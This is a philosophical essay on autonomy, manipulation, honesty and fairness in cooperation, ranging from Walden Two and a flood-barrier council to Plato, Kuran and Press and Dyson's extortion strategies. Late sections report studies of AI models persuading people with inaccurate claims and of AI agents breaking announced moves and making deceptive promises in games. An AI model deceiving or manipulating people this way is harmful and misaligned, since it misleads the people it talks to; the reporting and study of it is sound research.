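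Relational accounts also make autonomy depend on a person's social position. Marina Oshana argues that someone whom others can command in the central matters of her life isn't autonomous, even if she chose that position freely and is content in it. This fits the idea that people can't become self-governing just by coming to like obedience. But it also excludes a woman who, after years of thought, leaves a successful career to enter a convent with a strict vow of obedience. The Encyclopedia's entry notes that such accounts risk reserving autonomy for ways of life that the theorist already approves of. Paul Benson's condition is less demanding about circumstances. He holds that autonomous people must trust their own capacity to make decisions, and that people lose this trust if others keep telling them their judgement is worthless.

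A person can also be autonomous in general but not in one respect. A smoker who can't quit still runs the rest of her life. A member of Walden Two might choose her work and friends autonomously but have no real control over her willingness to share, so whether the members are autonomous may depend on which part of their lives is being considered.

### A master who never interferes

The political philosopher Philip Pettit offers a different reason for calling the members unfree. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that you lack freedom if another person has the power to interfere in your choices at will, even if he never uses it. His standard example is an enslaved person whose kindly owner lets her do as she likes. She can do so only while he stays kind, so she has reason to watch his moods and flatter him. Pettit calls this domination. A law can interfere with people without dominating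 them if they can control and contest it.

Six unelected Planners run Walden Two, and their board chooses replacements for those who leave. Members may take an objection to a rule to the managers and then to the Planners, but they may not argue about the rules with other members. In an extract printed in Education Week (1990), Frazier calls the majority in a democracy "despots" and wants government "for the benefit of all" instead. Pettit's view implies that the members are unfree even if the Planners always govern for everyone's benefit, because the members have no effective way to stop them from doing otherwise.

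The same problem can arise in ordinary cooperation. Suppose a landlord can evict tenants without a reason and invites them all to a monthly clean-up. He has never evicted anyone or mentioned that he could, and all the tenants come. Giving them secure leases would show how many came out of caution. But even if attendance stayed the same, Pettit would say that the leases had made the tenants freer, because their freedom depends on what the landlord could do to them, not on whether his power changed their behaviour.

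Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that we can explain what is wrong with such relationships without a separate idea of domination. A tenant who has to stay on good terms with her landlord can't both insult him and be sure of keeping her flat, so she already has fewer combinations of actions open to her. If there were no chance that he would evict her, they would see no loss of freedom. The disagreement matters most for very benevolent rulers like Frazier. For real landlords and governments, whose goodwill nobody can guarantee, both views are reasons for secure leases.

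### Four ways to raise contributions

Most efforts to raise cooperation involve adults who already have their own values, and the usual worry is that they will be manipulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys many competing definitions of manipulation, three of which are especially useful for judging attempts to raise contributions.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which works in a way that its targets are not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. Their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) adds that online manipulators target and exploit weak points in people's decision-making. Defining manipulation as hidden explains why it seems to threaten autonomy, since people can't reflect on an influence they don't notice. But the definition has trouble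 accounting for nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to miss.

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Nagging is difficult for this account, because a parent who gives in to a child's nagging and buys a phone needn't have any false belief or unsuitable emotion. In 2025, Noggle therefore widened the account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including giving in against one's better judgement.

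Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition of manipulation covers both deception and "playing upon a supposed weakness" of the target. He counts pressure as manipulative only when the influencer aims it at a weakness that will make it hard for the target to resist.

To compare these definitions, suppose a riverside town asks every household for €10 a month towards a flood barrier. Only 40% of households pay, and the council considers four ways to raise that figure:

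- Volunteers could go from door to door and ask people on the hill how they would feel if they lived by the river and their neighbours refused to help.
- The water bill could include the €10 automatically unless the household ticks a box to decline.
- Posters could show flooded kitchens and families on rooftops.
- The council could threaten to fine any household that doesn't pay.

| | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state or other mistake | Exploited weakness |
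|---|---|---|---|
| **Moral argument** | No | Only if it causes excessive guilt | Only if it targets people who can't say no |
| **Default** | Yes, if its effect is hard to notice | Yes, for people who pay by oversight or against their own judgement | Yes, if the council relies on inertia |
| **Fear campaign** | Usually not | Yes, if the fear exceeds the danger | Yes, if it targets anxious people |
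| **Threatened fine** | No | No | Usually not |

The volunteers appeal to feelings as well as reasons, but this alone doesn't make them manipulative. Someone who imagines her neighbour's flooded kitchen may notice a reason she already had. It would be different if a volunteer told a pensioner with €10 to spare for food that she would be to blame if a child drowned. Her guilt would be far out of proportion, so this would be manipulation on Noggle's account, even though the volunteer hides nothing. It would also be manipulation on Rudinow's account if he picked her because she can never say no.

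Defaults cause the most disagreement. Under *Online Manipulation*'s definition, whether the default is manipulative depends on how visible the box is, so a large notice explaining how the default works would remove the objection. The notice wouldn't satisfy Rudinow if the council still counted on people to put off ticking the box. On Noggle's account, it depends on whether each household makes a mistake. A household makes no mistake if it takes the default as a recommendation and rightly concludes that the barrier is worth €10, but it does if it decides to decline and never gets round to ticking the box.

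Defenders of defaults reply that the form must have some default, and that a form on which people pay only if they tick a box relies on inertia just as much. The Encyclopedia's entry answers that the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't justify using it to get a particular result. Passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into one another, for example, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

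The council could instead make every household tick "yes" or "no". Suppose 60% then say yes, compared with 40% who pay under the original form and 85% when payment is the default. If households that pay under one form would also pay under any form with a higher payment rate, then 20% of all households would agree if asked but don't pay under the original form, and 25% would refuse if asked but pay under the payment default. Both defaults misrepresent some households' wishes, but only the payment default takes money from people who don't want to give it. *The Fruits and Fallacies*, a libertarian critique of such policies, traces them to Skinner's hope of controlling conduct without coercion.

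Fear can be appropriate. If the river has a 1% chance of flooding the town each year, the chance of at least one flood in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Someone who hears "1%" and dismisses the risk may be less afraid than she should be, and a photograph may make her fear better match the danger. Graphic warnings about smoking are similar. But if the posters lead people to expect a flood this winter, their fear is excessive even if every word on the posters is true.

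Philosophers also disagree about whose standard of excess applies. Noggle's 1996 definition uses the influencer's own standard, so Werner (2024) calls it influencer-centred in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. By that standard, an official who sincerely but wrongly expects a flood this winter would not be manipulating anyone. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, under which the official's sincerity would not matter. The objective standard gives the frightened householder a better ground for complaint, while Noggle's better identifies people who deserve blame.

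The fine is the least manipulative method on all three definitions and may also be the most forceful. Joseph Raz says that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". The household knows what the council wants and how large the fine is, and can think clearly about both. Some philosophers count pressure short of coercion as manipulation. For Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, pressure becomes coercion when the incentive is so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist. On that view, a €12 fine might manipulate a household that a €1,000 fine would coerce, which is an odd distinction because the two notices differ only in the amount.

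An influence can therefore restrict autonomy without being manipulative. Whether the fine is objectionable depends largely on who imposed it. Pettit would regard the same fine as domination if an official invented it and nobody could appeal, but not if the residents voted for it and could repeal it.

Sarah Buss goes further and argues that the wrong of manipulation has relatively little to do with autonomy. The manipulator usually relies on the target to make her own choice, and Buss thinks autonomous people would not reject all manipulation, since courtship, for example, is full of it. Her argument is persuasive for harmless charm but less so for the flood barrier. A resident who pays out of exaggerated fear still makes her own choice, but she is worse at getting what she herself wants, because she may be giving up something she values more.

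### Learning not to want more

People sometimes come to accept a poor position without anyone setting out to influence them. Jon Elster analysed this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), which takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster was describing an unconscious process. Wanting what you can't have is painful, and people relieve the pain by ceasing to want it. Elster calls the result an adaptive preference and contrasts it with character planning, in which someone deliberately teaches herself to want what she can get.

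Suppose the farmers in a valley share an irrigation canal. Women do most of the unpaid clearing of the channels, but only men may sit on the committee that divides the water. One of the women, Leela, works harder than anyone and says she doesn't want to join the committee. Elster would say she lost the wish for a seat, or never formed it, because she couldn't have one. If so, her cheerful work would be weak evidence that the arrangement suits her.

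The philosopher Serene Khader warns against assuming this. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she wants us to treat oppressed people as agents who choose reasonably among limited options, and she opposes the tendency she sees in Martha Nussbaum and Susan Okin to portray women as mere victims of their cultures. Leela may want a seat very much but know that her family would lose its turn at the water if she asked for one. Not asking is then a sensible choice, and she lacks better options rather than a better understanding of her own interests.

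A confidential conversation might help distinguish these explanations. If Khader's explanation is right, Leela may say in private that she would take a seat if it were safe. If Elster's is right, she will sincerely say she would not. Opening the committee to women and guaranteeing every family's water would provide further evidence, though a woman who stayed away for years might just dislike meetings. The conversation also lets Leela speak for herself, which matters because outsiders can cite adaptive preferences to override people they claim to defend. The Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation raises a similar worry about critics who call ordinary people's choices manipulated because the critics would have chosen differently.

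In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes considered cases where such contentment benefits someone powerful. He distinguished winning an open conflict from keeping an issue off the agenda and from shaping people's desires so that no conflict arises. He thought this last way of securing compliance might be the most effective use of power, since people don't protest against an order they have learned to want. A committee that persuaded the women that clearing channels was their natural task would never need to vote down their complaints.

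Evidence for a conflict that never happened is hard to find. Lukes drew on Matthew Crenson's comparison of two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago adopted controls on air pollution in 1949, while Gary, which U.S. Steel dominated, waited until 1962. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power had kept the issue from coming up, even though the company did little. The comparison suggests that people in Gary would have acted sooner if a single company had not dominated the town. But Gary also had a strong party organisation that East Chicago lacked, and two towns are too few to separate the effects of these two differences.

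Elster objected that the powerful may benefit from people's contentment without having produced it, because people in a hopeless position may adapt on their own. Another difficulty is that Lukes, in 1974, counted influence as power only if it went against people's real interests, which he identified with what they would choose if they were relatively autonomous. We therefore need an account of autonomy before we can tell whether someone has exercised this kind of power. In Walden Two, Frazier clearly produced the members' contentment, but it is unclear whether they would choose the community if he had not.

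### Does every upbringing manipulate?

Frazier answers all these criticisms by saying that every society shapes its children before they can resist, and that Walden Two merely does it with more care and less pain. Parents use smiles and frowns, not arguments, to teach toddlers to share. If early influence makes a value inauthentic, nobody has any authentic values, and the members of Walden Two are no worse off than the rest of us.

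One premise of *The Parallel Manipulation Argument* is that, if earlier causes determine everything people do, a manipulated person's action doesn't differ from an ordinary one. This may be a serious challenge to free will, but even someone who accepts it needs to explain how a school that teaches children to question their teachers differs from one that teaches them not to.

Several of the accounts can't distinguish good schooling from skilful indoctrination. Frankfurt's separates willing cooperators from reluctant ones, but both kinds of upbringing can produce willing ones. Rudinow's definition seems to count all early training as exploiting a weakness, since small children are weak in almost every relevant way. The hidden-influence definition excludes too much if an influence counts as hidden only when an adult couldn't easily find out about it. Walden Two would then count as open, because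 Frazier explains his methods to any visitor who will listen.

Noggle's account does better because it focuses on what the child ends up believing and feeling. Learning to wait for soup involves no mistake, but the lesson of the coin toss does. Frazier is pleased that the losers direct any resentment at luck, where it is "more easily controlled". But Frazier himself decided that half of a group of hungry children should stand and watch the others eat, so a child who can feel annoyed at the coin but not at him has learned to misdirect a reasonable emotion. This would help keep the community peaceful even if its rules were unjust.

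Historical accounts of autonomy need some adjustment to deal with children. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess her values, but a three-year-old has hardly any such ability. We can instead ask whether the training leaves her able to examine and reject its results when she grows up. She may still be able to do this even though she learned to reflect from other people. A girl whose parents taught her arithmetic can use it to find a mistake in their bookkeeping. McLaughlin made much the same reply to Skinner in 1972, pointing out that some environments stimulate the ability to choose while others deaden it.

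By this standard, Frazier's programme is mixed. Self-control is useful for almost any purpose, including standing up to Frazier, so the lollipop lesson may well make children more autonomous. The training against envy and resentment is more worrying, because people who can't feel that others are taking advantage of them have lost one way of noticing it. The ban on arguing about the rules with other members is worse, because a critic may never find out that her neighbours share her doubts. The relational accounts help to explain why this matters, since most people need others to argue with to think well.

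Walden Two could test whether its upbringing leaves members able to judge the community for themselves. At 20, each member would read a full description of the training and its critics, then spend a year elsewhere with enough money to live on and a guaranteed place to come back to. If some stayed away and others returned with complaints, that would be good evidence that they could still judge for themselves. If everyone came back content, we would not know whether the community was an excellent place to live or had trained them too thoroughly to leave. It would then help to ask whether they could state the case against the community, and whether learning that a rule was harming them would change their minds.

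### Artificial agents

These accounts can apply to an AI agent only if it has something that counts as a desire. Frankfurt's also requires the agent to endorse some of its desires over others, and its judgement of a goal must affect whether it acts on that goal. Producing a sentence about what it ought to want isn't enough. A program that simply maximises points is at best a wanton. The Sugarscape agents that kept trading after researchers told them to exploit others acted against an instruction, but they may only have been following earlier, stronger training.

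An AI agent shaped entirely by training could still be autonomous, just as a child shaped by upbringing could. In both cases, we would have to ask whether they can examine what they were taught and revise it for reasons. Researchers could test this by giving a cooperative agent good evidence that a joint project harms outsiders, then checking whether it objects, keeps objecting when its partners press it, and gives way if they answer the objection. On a relational account, autonomy would also require the agent's objections to have some standing with the people and programs it works with.

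AI systems can also manipulate people, which raises the question of whether manipulation requires intent. Suppose the flood-barrier council uses an algorithm that tests thousands of messages and keeps those that raise the most money. The algorithm may select messages that terrify lonely people, although nobody at the council wanted that. Michael Klenk's account fits this case well because he defines manipulation by indifference to whether an influence shows people good reasons. If the council checked only how much money came in, it was indifferent in this way, and the residents can hold it responsible without first deciding whether an algorithm can intend anything.

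## What must people be able to know for their cooperation to count?

The flood-barrier council could raise more money without frightening anyone or relying on inertia. Suppose it prints on every bill that nine in ten households pay, when only four in ten do. Many residents are conditional cooperators, so they start paying, and within a year the figure is true. Suppose also that most residents would stop paying if they found out the council had made the figure up, because they would no longer trust it with their money.

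This cooperation lacks epistemic integrity, which requires that people receive honest information and can check and dispute it. Honest information excludes lies and also truths selected to mislead. Disputing a claim is of little use unless people can get mistakes corrected.

### Honesty and checking

A town can meet either demand without the other. Suppose the council's engineer sincerely tells residents that the yearly risk of a flood is 1% when it is really 0.1%. If she publishes her measurements and corrects errors that others find, the arrangement has epistemic integrity even while everyone pays because of her mistake. If the council locks the measurements away, residents can't discover the mistake, even though nobody has lied to them. Conversely, an official might lie about the risk even though anyone can read the river records in the library.

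Integrity also differs from autonomy. An official might truthfully tell a tenant that her landlord reads the list of households that don't pay. She can check this, and it doesn't mislead her, but she may pay because she fears eviction. The engineer's mistake misleads residents without manipulating them. They may weigh her estimate carefully and act on their own values, yet still pay for protection they hardly need.

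Few residents can interpret river measurements, so the test can't require everyone to check the evidence personally. It is enough if people independent of the council can examine the evidence and publish their findings without being punished. A right to inspect the records is little use if the only person who understands them works for the council and would lose her job for complaining.

### Plato's noble lie

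In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates wants the citizens of his ideal city to believe a story that translators often call the noble lie. According to the story, they all grew in the earth beneath the city, so the land is their mother and their fellow citizens are their brothers. The god who formed them mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and iron and bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. Socrates hopes that believing it will make people care more for the city and one another, and he would like even the rulers to believe it. His companion Glaucon doubts that the first generation would, but thinks later ones might.

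The council could defend its invented figure in the same way. Residents get a barrier that most of them want, and each pays only €10 a month. Plato compares useful falsehoods to a medicine that only doctors should handle, and the council may think it is similarly qualified to use them.

But a patient can ask another doctor, and a good doctor stops a treatment that does harm. If Plato's rulers believe the story too, nobody is left to notice when it does harm. The rulers may promote a craftsman's gifted child, but they alone judge who is gifted, and a craftsman who believes the story will take their mistakes for facts of nature.

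The defence also assumes that an honest appeal would have failed. The council could have asked each household to promise to pay if at least 80% of households did the same, and collected nothing until enough had promised. This pledge gives conditional cooperators the assurance they want without deceiving them. If too few households sign, the council learns that support is weak, which its invented figure would have hidden.

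### Could the council announce what it is doing?

John Rawls's publicity condition rules out noble lies as a basis for society. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people choose principles of justice on the understanding that everyone will know them and know that everyone else accepts them. Rawls later added that the full justification for these principles should be publicly available, so that social order doesn't depend on delusions about how institutions work.

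Kant proposed a similar test in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace*. An action that affects other people's rights is wrong if announcing the principle behind it would defeat its purpose. The council clearly fails this test, because most residents would stop paying if the bill said "We invent payment figures so that you will pay". But Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that a utilitarian may sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. On his view, the council's method could be justified if it did enough good and stayed secret.

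Publicity doesn't require full disclosure. A bus company can hide which buses its inspectors will board tomorrow, as long as it publishes the rule that they board some at random. Passengers who know the rule still have a reason to buy tickets.

Passing the test doesn't make an arrangement acceptable. Kant pointed out that someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide his principles, and the villagers who share grain under armed guard know exactly why they share. Failing the test doesn't always count against an arrangement either. Villagers might abandon a good clinic on learning that its founder belonged to a group they despise, which would reflect badly on them. We therefore have to ask why people would stop cooperating. The residents have a good reason to stop, since a council that invents payment figures may also invent its accounts.

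### Who produced the belief?

The philosopher Bernard Williams mocked Sidgwick's view as "Government House utilitarianism", a morality for colonial administrators who keep their reasoning from the people they govern. His *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) argues that people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power doesn't count if that power produced the acceptance. His *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) offers a way to apply this idea, which is to ask whether people would give up a belief if they understood how they had acquired it.

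Suppose residents think the council is entitled to bill them because nine in ten of their neighbours support the scheme. The council produced this belief, and residents would abandon it if they knew how it did so. The council therefore can't use their acceptance to show that its power is legitimate. It can still defend the barrier by citing the flood risk and the cost of repairs, because Williams's test rules out only their acceptance as evidence.

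Deciding how much influence amounts to producing a belief is harder, since every state runs schools that teach children to respect its laws. But someone who learned at school to believe in elections can still believe in them after discovering where the belief came from, whereas the residents would lose theirs. Williams's test gives a less clear answer for Walden Two, because the training there may also have shaped how members judge what they learn about that training.

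### Agreement and influence

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Jürgen Habermas distinguishes communicative action, in which people coordinate by reaching an agreement that each accepts for reasons, from strategic action, in which they try to get others to behave in a certain way. Someone who makes a serious assertion implicitly claims that it is true, that she means it and that it is appropriate for her to make it. She owes an answer to any listener who challenges one of these claims.

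If a resident asked how the council counted the households that pay, an honest answer would lead her to stop paying. The bill looks like a sincere report, but the council uses it only to get money, and it works only as long as residents don't realise this. Habermas calls this concealed strategic action. A published fine is openly strategic. It can satisfy Rawls's condition, since everyone may know the rule and the reasons for it, but a household that pays only to avoid the fine has complied without agreeing. Habermas doesn't condemn all strategic action, which includes ordinary bargaining between buyers and sellers.

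Many people who argue for a cause want both to reach agreement and to get a particular result. A volunteer may believe in the barrier, give good reasons for it and badly want the money. Raising a good objection is one way to tell which aim guides her. She is still trying to reach agreement if she answers it or admits that she has no answer, but probably not if she changes the subject and asks for the money again.

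The engineer passes all of these tests, even if every resident would stop paying on learning that her estimate was wrong. She could announce her method without defeating its purpose, and she would answer anyone who questioned it. The tests concern whether people would withdraw on discovering how someone secured their cooperation, not whether they would withdraw on learning something new about the river.

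### When most people pretend to agree

A population can be badly misinformed even if nobody in authority lies. The economist Timur Kuran, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), describes preference falsification, in which people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. Each person who does this also gives everyone else false evidence about how many people agree with them.

Suppose ten households, A to J, each give a day's work a month to a road scheme run by the village headman. Eight privately want to end the scheme, and only households I and J like it. Objecting openly is risky, but less so when others object too, so each household waits until a certain number of others have objected.

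| Household | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Others who must object first** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Never objects | Never objects |

A objects publicly whatever the others do. B and C would each join if two others had objected, but only A has, so they and everyone after them stay quiet. Public support is 90%, although 80% of households privately object.

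Then the headman insults B, who now needs only one other objector. B joins A, and then C, who needs two others, joins them. With three households objecting, D joins, then E, F, G and H in turn. Public support falls from 90% to 20%, although nobody has changed their mind about the road. If C had needed three others, the protest would have stopped at A and B, and public support would have fallen only to 80%. Even someone who knew every household's private opinion could not have predicted the collapse without knowing these thresholds too.

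Kuran used this model to explain the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe. About 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October, and several hundred thousand were marching by the end of the month. In a survey a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise. This fits a society in which people had hidden their opinions from one another. But researchers can rarely measure thresholds in advance, so the model can explain either stability or collapse once the outcome is known. People also have reason to claim that they always opposed a regime once it has fallen.

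Researchers can estimate hidden opposition by asking questions that don't reveal any individual's view. In a large district, they could give half the residents three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half would get the same three plus "I support the road scheme". If the averages were 1.5 and 1.7, the difference would mean that about 20% support the scheme. This method works only if people trust that nobody can work out their view from the number they give.

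### Persuasion by AI

Residents who doubt the council's figure have one claim to check, but an AI system asking for their money could make dozens in a few minutes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. They then used another language model with web search to check 466,769 of the models' factual claims. In a sample, the checking model's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

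Models told to focus on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point, although *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites another study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive.

Models that offered more facts were often less accurate. In fact-checking, 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were rated accurate when its instructions emphasised information, compared with 78% under other instructions. However, the inaccuracy may not have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to fabricate information, it was no more persuasive. This is a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.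 More persuasive models also weren't always less accurate, since larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate than smaller ones with the same additional training.

A second set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to prepare. The AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters. After about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters remained about four points behind. But when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

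Without these limits, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when restricted. Over the median conversation length of 14 minutes, 37 claims is about one every 23 seconds. Listeners were also poor at noticing errors. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Being free to question claims therefore does little to protect people who can't tell which ones to question. Slower conversations might help, but the experiment doesn't show whether the restricted AI lost its advantage because people scrutinised it more or because it said less.

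The same researchers also tested whether AI could get people to give money. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. Someone who counted only donations would have preferred the AI, but wouldn't have known whether what it told donors was true.

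The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Some donors might have given less had they known, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who took part in a follow-up five to ten months later. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

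### Agents whose words and actions differ

Researchers can study honesty among AI agents by comparing what they announce with what they do. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. Each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group and then chose its actual move. In one game, the Diner's Dilemma, the agents split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive meal, but all do better if everyone orders the cheap one.

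| Model | Announcements broken | What the agents ordered | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | 98.4% | Cheap, almost always | 2.99 |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.7% | Expensive | 2.00 |

The Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive meal but then ordered the cheap one. They broke their announcements about as often as the GPT agents, but their cooperation rate was nearly the opposite. Either rate alone would misrepresent these groups.

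A broken announcement doesn't always deceive the other agents, because they saw everyone's announcements and moves after each round and could learn that "expensive" meant "cheap". Claude-Opus-4.6 also changed its behaviour between rounds, breaking every announcement in the first round of this game but only 6% in the second. Few of the broken announcements by Llama and GPT agents in this game came from changes of mind, since in more than 90% of cases the private plan already described the mismatch between announcement and move. Shi and colleagues caution that these written plans may not reflect how the models reach their decisions.

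Some mismatches between words and actions look more like confusion. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes an exchange in which Claude proposed that both players cooperate, then defected while its partner cooperated. In another, Claude described mutual defection as cooperation, which suggests that it had mixed up the options. Intent is also hard to judge in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), because the experimenters chose the agents' announcements for them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues found that nine models departed from 56.6% of these announcements in one-round games.

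Deception can persist as cooperation rises. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave a public goods game a manager who could reward and punish players. Qwen agents contributed nothing when they had no manager and could not communicate. With a manager and open communication, they contributed in 56–76% of cases, but 13–33% of their messages containing a promise were still deceptive. Communication may explain most of the increase in cooperation, because Qwen agents reached 62% with communication and no manager. Seyedin and colleagues credit enforcement instead. They also counted any contribution above zero as cooperation, so an agent that promised 15 tokens and gave one would raise both the cooperation rate and the deception rate.

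Three other models never broke promises when everyone could see whom the manager punished, but broke them in 2–4.3% of cases when punishment was anonymous. This might mean that openness encourages honesty, though each version had only five runs and the differences are small.

The same motive may encourage both cooperation and deception. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) simulated a community of 25 GPT-4o agents that worked, traded and sometimes attacked one another. Instructions emphasising power correlated with more deception (0.87) and more cooperation (0.67). An agent pursuing power has reason to form alliances as well as to mislead its rivals. However, another language model classified the behaviour and may have misclassified some of it.

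False statements can even accompany better results for the group. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents draw on a shared natural resource while competing and attacking one another. In some versions, agents could declare whom they planned to attack next. They acted against 44% of these declarations even without permission to lie, and 65% with permission. Yet the share of runs in which the resource ran out and everyone lost fell from 40% without declarations to 7% with them. But individual agents' survival rate also fell, from 65% to 35%.

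The experimenters had also falsely told the agents that they could regenerate the resource. In a further test, they left this false belief in place but told some groups how much of the resource remained. When it was plentiful, these groups preserved 57% of it, compared with 73% in groups that didn't know. Honest information had made the agents less restrained, as defenders of noble lies fear. But all the informed groups lasted until the end of the game, so they didn't need the extra restraint to survive that long. Similarly, if residents learned that floods were rarer than they thought and paid less towards the barrier, the cooperation rate would fall, perhaps only because they had been paying for more protection than they needed.

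## Can a highly cooperative outcome be unfair?

Two players can cooperate freely and with full information and still divide the benefits very unequally. *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can force such a division on the other. She rewards him just enough to make cooperation his best choice, and defects often enough to take most of the gain. Press and Dyson call this extortion, although the rules of the game allow it.

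### How extortion works

Suppose Vera and Tom play for a very long time with the usual points. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Vera bases each choice only on the previous round. She cooperates with probability 11/13 if both cooperated, 1/2 if only she did, and 7/26 if only Tom did. If both defected, she defects again.

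If Tom always cooperates, Vera cooperates in some share *c* of the rounds. She cooperates with probability 11/13 after a round in which she cooperated and 7/26 after a round in which she defected. In the long run her share stays the same from one round to the next, so

*c* = (11/13)*c* + (7/26)(1 − *c*)

Multiplying both sides by 26 gives 26*c* = 22*c* + 7 − 7*c*, so *c* = 7/11. Tom earns 3 points in the rounds when Vera cooperates and nothing in the rest, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. Vera earns 3 points in 7/11 of the rounds and 5 in the other 4/11, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. Tom always cooperates and Vera cooperates 7/11 of the time, so the overall cooperation rate is 9/11, or about 82%.

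Tom can't improve his position by cooperating less.

| What Tom does | Cooperation rate | Vera's points per round | Tom's points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tosses a coin | 40% | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 82% | 3.73 | 1.91 |

If we count only what each player earns above the 1 point from mutual defection, Vera gains three times as much as Tom whenever there is any gain. Press and Dyson prove this with determinants, but there is a shorter argument. The last column below compares Vera's chance of cooperating in the next round with what she has just done, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0.

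| Last round | Vera's gain | Tom's gain | Vera's gain minus 3 × Tom's | Change in Vera's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 − 1 = −4/26 |
| Only Vera cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 − 1 = −13/26 |
| Only Tom cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 − 0 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Each number in the last column is the number to its left divided by 26. Vera's cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever, so over a long game the changes in the last column average out to zero. The numbers to their left must then average zero too, so Vera's average gain is three times Tom's, however he plays.

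If Vera chose a factor of 1 instead of 3, she could play tit-for-tat, copying Tom's last move, and they would earn the same. As the factor grows, the most she can earn approaches 13/3, or about 4.33, while Tom's best score falls towards 1 and he has less reason to cooperate. But as long as Tom always cooperates, the cooperation rate stays above two thirds, whatever factor she chooses.

Vera doesn't need to deceive Tom. She could show him her four probabilities before they start, and he would still earn the most by always cooperating, so her strategy passes Kant's publicity test. The outcome is also efficient in economists' usual sense, because no pattern of play would give Tom more without giving Vera less. Press and Dyson compare his position to that of the responder in an ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with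 nothing.

### How people respond to extortion

Many people turn such offers down. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 biology students each play 60 rounds against a computer program, without telling them whether their partner was a person. Half faced extortionate programs, and half faced generous ones, which also tie the two players' scores together but aren't designed to earn more than their partners. Against every program, a student could expect to earn the most by always cooperating.

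The students cooperated 67.7% of the time with the generous programs and 34.2% with the extortionate ones. The extortionate programs earned more than their partners but less than the generous programs did. One extortionate program, which enforced a factor of 3 as Vera does, made 19.2 cents a round, about half of what it would have made from students who always cooperated. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students playing against extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those playing against generous programs.

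Against the strongest extortion, a student who cut her cooperation by 10% lowered her own earnings by 1.1 cents a round and the program's by 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret students' refusal to cooperate as punishment for unfairness, and more than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. But the extortionate programs always began by defecting and never cooperated after mutual defection, while the generous ones began by cooperating and sometimes cooperated after mutual defection. Students facing extortion therefore had fewer chances to discover that cooperation paid, and some may have refused to cooperate out of confusion rather than indignation.

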